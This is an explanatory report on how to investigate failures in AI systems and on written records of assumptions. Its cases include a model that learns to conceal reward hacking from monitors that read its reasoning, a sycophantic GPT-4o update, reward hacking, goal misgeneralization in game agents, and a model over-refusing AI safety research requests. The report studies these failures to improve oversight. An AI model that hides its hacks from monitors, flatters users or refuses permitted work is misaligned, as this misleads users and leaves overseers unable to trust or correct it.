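The system at Guam originally monitored everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. It produced many false alarms, so in 1993 managers prepared new settings, meant to be temporary, that suppressed warnings within 54 nautical miles. This switched off about 96% of the monitored area, leaving only a ring one nautical mile wide at the edge. The settings took effect in February 1995. An inspector noticed them that July but asked for no action, a software update in 1996 kept them, and inspectors missed them in May 1997. A simulation after the crash showed that, with the original settings, the system would have warned the controllers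 64 seconds before impact, which the official investigators considered long enough to save the aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which ran the inquiry, attributed the crash largely to pilot error. It named the switched-off system as a contributing factor but made no recommendations about it. Greenwell and Knight argue that the board missed two lessons. First, changing a system's settings can invalidate a safety argument as easily as changing its code, so every settings change needs a safety analysis. The FAA had let 193 facilities adjust their own settings with no guidance or review. Second, people make mistakes when maintaining software as well as when operating it, and the system needs protection against both.

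The Board may have thought the FAA was already dealing with the problem, since the agency announced a national review nine days after the crash and soon tightened its rules. But the Houston accident came five months later and involved the same kind of error that investigators had found at Dulles in 1994.

Aviation relies on several barriers to stop aircraft flying into the ground, and on the assumption that they won't all fail together. In the crash of flight 801, two barriers that looked independent may have failed for much the same reason, which also deserved more attention. The crew largely ignored the altitude callouts from their on-board warning system, possibly because such systems were known for false alarms over Guam. The managers had switched off the controllers' warning system because of false alarms too.

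This history is good evidence that investigators can find a fault without learning enough from it, but weaker evidence for the method. The FAA had no written safety case, so Greenwell and colleagues reconstructed one, knowing which accidents would follow. They present the benefit as a hypothesis and report no controlled test. The hypothesis also depends on the FAA acting on each lesson, though it had rejected some of the Board's recommendations. Greenwell later developed the approach under the name Pandora.

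Their own repair shows how easily a corrected assumption can also be false. After the 1995 accident, they replace the vague "alert" with the statement that visual and aural alerts are enough to notify controllers. Within two years, the covered speaker in Maryland made that statement false in practice. They leave the Maryland accident out of the exercise.

An investigator who follows a safety case also follows its mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) studied three safety cases and found that logical fallacies were common enough to matter. If a claim doesn't follow from its evidence, the system can fail even when every assumption behind the claim is true.

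### Three ways to read a failure

Bennaceur and colleagues adapted this kind of reasoning to trained models in a framework called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail). They read each failure as evidence of at least one of three problems, and each has its own repair:

- The assumptions about the world are incomplete, so the team writes down the missing condition.
- The requirement is vague or unrealistic, so the team rewrites it.
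- The system doesn't do enough to meet the requirement, so the team changes the data, the model or the program around it.

Before choosing, the team checks whether the failure happened under conditions the system is supposed to handle. In their braking example, Bennaceur and colleagues count a missed pedestrian in 50% fog as a real failure, but treat extreme fog as outside the intended conditions.

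This check is necessary because no camera works in every kind of weather. But a team could also use it to excuse almost any failure by redrawing the conditions of use afterwards. Writing down a numerical limit before testing makes this harder. If a team does narrow the conditions, it also has to stop people from using the car outside them.

### Testing the causes in a simulated car

The researchers tried REAL on the automatic braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The pedestrian detector was YOLOv5s, a small standard model trained on ordinary photographs. A search program generated traffic scenes and favoured those that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking. The researchers then varied one factor at a time, such as the weather or the pedestrian's size, distance or clothing.

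From the start, the detector sometimes missed adults. It consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Bright clothing made the car brake late for at least one adult, and in fog the detector missed every child. The researchers grouped these failures under size, visual contrast and visibility, then tried several repairs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the detector | A standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
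| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

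Training on the 1,000 examples comes closest to confirming the diagnosis. If the false assumption was that the original photographs contained enough small figures, adding small figures should remove the failure, and it did. But the new examples also came from the simulator. The detector had learned from photographs, so the extra training may have taught it what CARLA's pedestrians look like, whatever their size. That would help explain why it had sometimes missed adults, and why the same examples solved the problem with fog (though some of them may have shown poor visibility). Training another copy on 1,000 simulated adults would help separate the two explanations. If that copy also prevented collisions with children, size was not the main problem.

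A team that tried only the repair with 50 examples might have concluded that the training data weren't to blame, when the change was probably just too small. An investigator should therefore check that a change actually altered the suspected cause before interpreting the result.

Gentle braking prevented most of the collisions without changing the detector. It is a sensible repair, but we learn little from it about why the detector's confidence was low for children. When failures stop after a change, that is evidence about their cause only if the change acted on the cause itself and not on something downstream of it.

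The researchers' explanation for the larger detector's late braking also needs a test. They attribute it to slower processing, 7.22 milliseconds per image compared with 5.62 for the small detector. But at 50 km/h a car travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, which seems too little to explain a collision unless the delay builds up elsewhere in the system. Adding the same delay to the small detector would show whether it causes late braking.

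The samples are small as well. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 26%. The original fog test used five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repeat also used five, success in all of them would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 48%.

Bennaceur and colleagues say they did not compare REAL with another way of working, involved no practitioners, and grouped the failures largely by hand. They attribute the improvements to standard techniques, such as further training, and say REAL provided the structure for choosing among them. A team without REAL might have thought of the same repairs.

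### When several components share the blame

The braking system has one trained part. Many systems have several, each working on the output of the one before, and it may be unclear which part was wrong. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this problem in image-captioning software in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017). A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the picture. A language model, which can't use the picture, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the picture best.

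One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector gave the word "blender" a middling score of 0.57, the language model generated an implausible sentence containing it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Any of these three components could have prevented the mistake.

Correcting a component's output can even make the final result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the researchers removed that word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, described a person instead. So an investigator who corrects a real error and sees no improvement can't conclude that the error was harmless.

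Nushi and colleagues dealt with this by using people to simulate better components. They paid online workers to correct one component's output, then fed the corrected version back into the system, where other components ran as usual. Workers then rated the final captions. The study covered 1,000 images, and the full set of corrections cost $1,850.

| Component corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption | Relative improvement |
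|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Since even the designers misjudged their own system, a team shouldn't rely on its own guess about which component to examine first.

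On average, the components interacted less than the examples suggest. The three separate corrections gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting everything together gained 29.1. Some interactions may have cancelled each other out, though. When workers corrected only the activities that the detector had listed, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't make a sensible sentence from the corrected words.

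These figures show where a repair would help most, which isn't always where the fault is. The reranker comes last, so a person who picks the best of its top ten captions can hide mistakes that the detector and language model made earlier. To trace the cause, an investigator would correct the components in order, from the earliest, and note when the failure disappears. Sometimes it will disappear only after two components are corrected together, and then the record should include both.

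The method needs outputs that people can read and correct. It suits a group of AI agents that pass each other written instructions, but not a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

### What investigators can recover without an assumption record

If nobody wrote down what the builders believed, investigators can still study the training data and saved copies of the model. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples most affected a particular output. The direct way is to retrain the model without an example and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of examples. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) popularised an approximation. If training example z counted slightly more, the model's loss on a case x would change in proportion to

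−∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights. H describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrains those weights. An example has a large influence on a case if the two push the weights in closely related directions.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found the approximation fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied a version of it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the larger models, the most influential training passages tended to share an idea with the output, not just its wording. But the estimated influence of a passage fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, so this kind of search can miss relevant text. An investigator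 should treat the results as leads and check the important ones by retraining a model, perhaps a smaller one, without those passages.

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour began. If the behaviour appears during training and then persists, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half the run, and repeat. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests. The provenance record then shows what changed at that point, such as a new batch of data or a new reward. To confirm the cause, the team can restart training from the checkpoint just before the change and leave the change out. The search is less reliable if the behaviour grew gradually or came and went.

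These methods would reveal more about some assumptions than others. The table gives the likely results for four cases from earlier in the report and for one hypothetical change to the reward.

| False assumption | Training-data attribution | Comparing checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma get the same care as others | Leads to asthmatic patients who survived, whose charts would show intensive care | Little help if the model learned the pattern early and kept it |
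| Cost measures medical need | Leads to patients whose costs are all correct | No help: every checkpoint learned from the same label |
| The photographs contain enough small pedestrians | Lists the photographs that are there, so someone has to notice what is missing | No help: the small figures were missing throughout |
| The dock and the north end are different things in training | Leads to successful deliveries, all of them correct | May show when the robot began to head north |
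| A reward added halfway through will change only the model's tone | May lead to the examples that earned the reward | Shows when other behaviour changed, and the log shows what was new |

Attribution is most useful when some training examples differ from the rest in a way that explains the failure, and least useful when every example rests on the same false assumption, as when cost was used to measure need. The investigator would find thousands of accurate insurance claims and no reason to suspect any of them. An entry reading "cost measures need" would have led the investigator directly to ask whether it does.

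These methods also can't recover what the builders had considered. Investigators may work out that cost was a bad label and still not know whether the team never thought about it, or tested the assumption and got the wrong answer. If nobody thought about it, the team needs to search for other proxies it has taken for granted. If a test gave the wrong answer, the team needs to recheck every other assumption that passed the same kind of test.

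## Specification failures: what investigators used to find the cause

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described training runs that rewarded or penalised the wrong thing. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's staff found the cause by comparing saved responses with their rewards, without needing a written list of assumptions. The other cases give less support for relying on logs alone.

All of these failures involve reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a language model's responses. Developers combine many signals, so they can easily miss one that rewards something strange.

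### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

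Creature talk increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

Part of the explanation was the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so staff suspected that training was amplifying the habit. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage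 the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score responses that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This comparison holds the task constant, but not the rest of the response. A response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Staff could separate the two by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in a saved response and scoring both versions. Training would have encouraged goblins in either case, so the diagnosis survives. The repair is less secure, because a reward that likes a whole manner of writing could produce another tic once the goblins are gone. OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in GPT-5.5's training data, which suggests that the problem was wider than two words. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

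The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain why goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. It also described a feedback loop. Some of the model's responses go into supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. If the examples contain goblins, the next model writes about them more. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins.

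The matching curves are good evidence of transfer, though a second reward that favoured creatures under every prompt could have produced them too. The curves also don't show how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much came from reused responses.

The false assumption was that a reward applied under one personality would change the model only under that personality. OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone had written this assumption down, and OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly".

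About four months passed between the first count and mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. The investigation itself may have taken little of that time, since nobody was alarmed in November. The delay mattered because GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Like the gentle braking that protected children in the simulated car, the instruction limits the effect without removing the cause.

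OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment confirming that the reward caused the goblin mentions. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality, but that only stopped people from using the prompt that produced the most mentions. To test the reward's effect, OpenAI would have to train a model without it and change nothing else. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so even if a successor never mentioned goblins, that wouldn't show which change had worked.

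### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update much faster. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

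Finding the cause was harder. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". On 2 May the company published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It still gave only an "early assessment", though Willison (2025) compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

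The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the clicks had probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Memory, which lets the model draw on what it knows about a user, had increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

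An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7. Two new signals each give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9, and each takes 15% of the total weight. With only one of them in use, the scores are

frank: 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.77

flattering: 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.73

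so training still favours frankness. With both, the scores are

frank: 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.74

flattering: 0.70 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.76

and training favours flattery. Taking out either new signal would cure the problem. An investigator who tried removing only one would blame it and clear the other, when the fault lies in the combination.

OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments independently and then combined them. It evaluated the combined model before release, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model. Such tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had just started to use as a reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, the reward will encourage it and the flattering model will score well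 in the test. The builders of the cost-prediction software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the same problem, because more cost data couldn't show that cost was a bad measure of need.

People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before release, which they call a "vibe check". They didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about the change in tone and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good numbers, and it released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

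Afterwards, the company started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to block launches over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an extra test phase for volunteers, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

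The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's first explanation links to a version dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. In its longer account, OpenAI says it treats its offline evaluations, which it runs on fixed datasets, as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". This states a modelling assumption clearly, but OpenAI published it a week after the assumption had failed. Neither account mentions an earlier record of it, or of the belief that changes which helped separately would also help together.

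### A penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI warned in March 2025 that this works only if training does not target the reasoning itself. If developers apply strong supervision to it, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

Google later measured this effect in a small run that was not part of any model it released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally affecting the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main ones.

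| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for words like "hack" would have thought it was going well. The 61% also exaggerates how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the hacks it did mention fell by only about a tenth:

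(1.26 × 0.636) / 0.888 ≈ 0.90

Under the same assumption, the silent ones roughly quadrupled. So the model probably also started describing some of its hacks in blander language, which a more careful reader could still have recognised.

Google had better evidence about the cause than OpenAI did in either of its cases. After Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is close to a confirming experiment, although "comparable" runs may have differed in other ways. It is unclear from the passage Cheng quotes how Google noticed the mistake or how long that took. Google analysed an existing run to estimate the effect of training on reasoning, so it may have found the mistake before the symptom.

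The builders of this run assumed that the penalty would affect the model's shortcuts and not its descriptions of them. When that assumption failed, it also damaged some of the evidence. Investigators often start with saved reasoning, which is part of a provenance record, but in this run the saved reasoning revealed less about the model's hacks as training went on.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in models it did release. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists two exceptions to the company's rule against training on written reasoning. One was a technical error that let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in computer use, office work or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic could count the affected episodes but was uncertain how much they had changed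 the final model's reasoning. Measuring that effect would require something like Google's comparison run as well as a log of what the reward code saw.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error that exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, and which Anthropic had already disclosed in that model's system card. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this. In an updated version of its April report, Anthropic wrote that its errors in training and other processes did not pose significant safety risks for a model at that level, but reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future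 models". Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses the company's August risk report, which again mentions exposed reasoning, though some of this may be from the same errors.

### How the cases compare

| | Goblins | GPT-4o update | Gemini run | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Creature words | Flattery and validation | Less talk of hacking, more silent hacking | Unclear |
| Time to a cause | About four months from the first count | About a week, to a provisional explanation | Not given in the passage Cheng quotes | Unnoticed while it affected two earlier models |
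| Main evidence | Saved responses, reward scores and fine-tuning data | List of changes, test results and user feedback | Saved solutions and reasoning, and a comparison run | Count of affected episodes |
| False assumption | A reward for one personality affects only that one | Changes that help separately help together, and users' approval means a good answer | The penalty acts only on shortcuts | Reward code can't see the reasoning |
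| On record beforehand | No sign of it | The requirement, but apparently not the assumptions | The general danger, in OpenAI's warning | The aim, at least once Anthropic had disclosed the earlier error |

The times aren't directly comparable because the goblin investigation ended with a specific reward that staff could remove, while the GPT-4o investigation ended after a week with a list of changes that "may have played a part". The goblin investigation was also easier because a search for one word finds the affected responses, and the rest serve as a comparison. Flattery has no such marker, and deciding whether a compliment is sycophantic takes judgement.

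The GPT-4o case also shows that logs are weakest when several changes go in together. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed, but a list of changes doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs. OpenAI's account doesn't report any such runs, and the company had reason to restore the old model first and investigate later.

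Anthropic's April report describes a smaller problem that staff diagnosed more carefully. A model had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Before repairing anything, staff showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts were causing the refusals. They traced this to an imbalance between two sets of safety training data and corrected the imbalance without adding any examples of AI safety research. Anthropic says that it repairs subtle problems only when it is confident of the cause, and that it does not use its main audits and monitors to develop repairs. Otherwise, staff might adjust the model until these checks no longer detected a problem, without learning what had caused it.

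### What outsiders can't see

These are all companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Companies have little reason to publish a long investigation that found nothing, so failures that left clear traces in the logs are probably overrepresented. The goblin case is evidence that saved responses and rewards can be enough to find the cause, but not of how often they are.

An outsider also can't tell whether the assumptions were in some internal document. Companies do write some down. For example, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a "Key assumptions" section in its assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. OpenAI might have had a design note explaining why nobody expected the Nerdy reward to affect other personalities. If so, the note didn't prevent the failure, which would count against assumption records. If there was no note, the case gives no evidence on whether one would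 have helped.

The accounts also do not give the number of hours staff spent, so nobody can compare the time needed to keep an assumption record with the time spent on the investigation it might have shortened.

### Would good logs have been enough?

The goblin case is the strongest argument for relying on provenance records. Nobody would have thought to write "our rewards don't favour goblins", and a list of assumptions with an entry for every word would be useless. Saved responses let staff ask a question that nobody had thought of when training began. With a tool like Codex, software can do much of the searching as well as the logging.

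But OpenAI had a clue in November and missed what it meant. To someone who only counts words, a rise in goblins is a harmless quirk. It looks more serious beside an entry like this:

> Training with the Nerdy reward does not change how the model writes under any other personality.

If that is false, other rewards may be leaking too, including some that affect more than vocabulary. So an entry about personalities would have given staff a reason to look further while there may still have been time to fix GPT-5.5's training data.

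The entry would also have given staff a reason to run a test before release, comparing the model's writing without the Nerdy prompt before and after training. Checking every word would produce too many false alarms, so staff could first find the words that the Nerdy reward favours, then check whether those words have become more common under other personalities. They would need the saved scores to find the words, and the recorded assumption to see why they should look for them elsewhere.

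Such an entry is easy to write now that everyone knows about the goblins, and Johnson and Holloway warned about this kind of hindsight. The GPT-4o update is a fairer example because people at OpenAI were discussing sycophancy before the release. An entry stating that the update didn't make the model more sycophantic would have needed a test, and writing it would have revealed that the release process had none. The Model Spec already included a requirement against sycophancy, but that hadn't prompted anyone to add a test.

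A failed test might not have stopped the release, though. OpenAI had already overruled its testers, and it could have overruled a poor score on a new evaluation when so many other numbers looked good. The part of an entry that sets the response in advance and gives someone the authority to carry it out might have stopped the release. OpenAI's later commitment to let behaviour problems block a launch serves much the same purpose.

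The errors at Anthropic suggest that stating an assumption does little good if nobody tests it. Redwood Research thinks that someone who inspected 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are faulty and the examples are a fair sample, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

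The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require inspecting about 30,000 examples. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests automatically changing only the reasoning in a saved episode and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

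Redwood Research says the inspection works only if somebody has told the inspector that the reward code wasn't supposed to see the model's reasoning. Otherwise, an inspector could read all 100 examples, find the reasoning in eight of them, and see nothing wrong.

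## Goal misgeneralization: whether a record could have warned or explained

OpenAI's staff traced the goblins to a reward that favoured goblins. Goal misgeneralization can't be traced to a faulty reward, because every reward was correct and the model learned a goal other than the intended one that earned the same reward in training. The false assumption is about which of several equally rewarded goals the model will learn, and often the builders haven't noticed that there is more than one.

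Goal misgeneralization makes logs much less useful, because an investigator who reads the saved episodes will see a model doing the right thing and earning reward for it thousands of times. Video games are the easiest place to judge whether a written assumption would have helped more, because researchers know exactly what the training contained.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well trained agents perform on levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Software generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

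In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and changed nothing else. The agents still jumped over obstacles, avoided enemies and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. This happened in several training runs with different random starting points.

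The number of coins collected doesn't show this clearly, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at staying alive. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see.

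They also trained agents on a mixture of levels, and found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. The pressure on the agent was slight. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.5% of the randomised levels, then ignoring it costs at most

0.02 × (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9% of the available reward.

A little variation doesn't always work so well. In another of their games, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still ran to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The agent still relied on location until that region was quite large, probably because heading for the top right still brought it near the cheese. The random coins in CoinRun weren't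 tied to the usual location in this way.

### Shields without monsters

The coincidence in CoinRun is visible on the screen. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a similar coincidence is harder to see. An agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing a point each time a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, each of which earns no points but destroys the next monster that hits the agent.

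The researchers trained one agent on games lasting 25 steps and tested it on games lasting 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. In a longer game, the agent often destroys every monster, which makes shields useless. The agent kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games was enough to fix the problem.

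In training, the agent earned points for collecting some apples but never for collecting shields. Training therefore provided the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but an agent that preferred shields did well enough in short games without using it. The failure was also partial, since the agent collected fewer shields than one that always preferred them would have.

The provenance record for this agent would contain the line "episode length: 25". The assumption behind that line is that 25 steps are enough to show the agent every kind of situation it will meet. That assumption was false because the agent's success created a new kind of situation.

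### An entry for CoinRun

The table gives an entry that would have caught the CoinRun failure. The number of levels and the threshold are illustrative.

| Field | Entry C-1 |
|---|---|
| Statement | An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end learns to go to the coin |
| Supports | The claim that a high score on new levels shows an ability to collect coins |
| Grounds | The coin is the only source of reward |
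| Rival goals | Run right, or go to the end wall |
| Test | Put the coin in a random reachable place in 1,000 new levels. Run the agent through them with the coin visible, then with it invisible. The assumption holds if the agent gets the visible coin in at least 30 percentage points more levels |
| If it is false | Randomise the coin's position in at least 2% of training levels, retrain and repeat the test |

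An agent that sought the coin and nearly always reached it would beat the invisible-coin baseline by about 40 points. The agent in the 2023 replication beat its baseline by 3.6 points. With 1,000 levels in each condition, chance could shift the difference by about 4 points either way, so the test would easily distinguish these two agents.

Entry A-12, on patients with equal predicted costs, had no field for rival goals. The field matters in the coin example because the grounds are true but don't support the statement. The coin was the only source of reward, but running right led to it every time. Filling in the field would require asking what else would have earned the same reward. Reward Reports also leave out that question.

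### Who would have thought to write it?

The game's designers had already written down the relevant fact in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which says the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That phrase includes both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. But the designers were describing their game, and they wanted to know whether agents could handle new levels from the same generator. The coin's fixed position didn't matter for that purpose. It became a modelling assumption only when somebody wanted to conclude that the agent had learned to seek coins.

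A datasheet for CoinRun would therefore have included the fact but no warning, because nobody had connected the fact to the conclusion that depended on it. The fact itself was easy to see, unlike the reasoning behind Ariane 5's unprotected variables.

Some people predicted this kind of failure. Langosco and colleagues credit the maze with the cheese to a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, and another of their games to a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. But Hubinger and Barnett were designing games to produce the failure, so they could start with a rival goal and build a world around it. That is much easier than looking at an existing system and picking out the one coincidence that will matter.

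Barnett's game also shows that asking what was always true when the agent earned a reward isn't enough. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. To find this assumption beforehand, a team would have to ask which steps towards the reward were useful only because something was scarce.

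The assumption behind another case from Shah and colleagues would have been easier to record. They used an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert partner that already knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that went the wrong way, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. The designers had included the expert so that the agent would learn from it. When they added it, they could have written down the assumption that the partner always knows the right order.

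### Why a complete record of the data isn't enough

Suppose a team managed to list every regularity in its training data. It still couldn't work out which goal the model had learned. Shah and colleagues put this in terms of two versions of a model, f₁ and f₂, with different weights. Both can do well on the training data,

s(f₁, D_train) ≈ s(f₂, D_train)

where s is the score, while f₁ does far better than f₂ on the data the model meets later. Which version the developers get depends on chance, including the random weights at the start of training, and on the model's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

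In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. Models that do equally well on held-out data can behave differently in use, because many patterns explain the training data equally well. As with the pneumonia patients, the held-out data contain the same coincidences as the training data. An agent that runs to the right gets a perfect mark on every new CoinRun level with the coin at the end.

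Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an investigator comparing two goals, G₁ and G₂, after watching the model's behaviour in training, B,

P(G₁ | B) / P(G₂ | B) = [P(B | G₁) / P(B | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the first fraction on the right is 1, and more episodes of the same kind will not change it. The result then depends only on the second fraction, which is the investigator's prior opinion about which goals this sort of model tends to learn.

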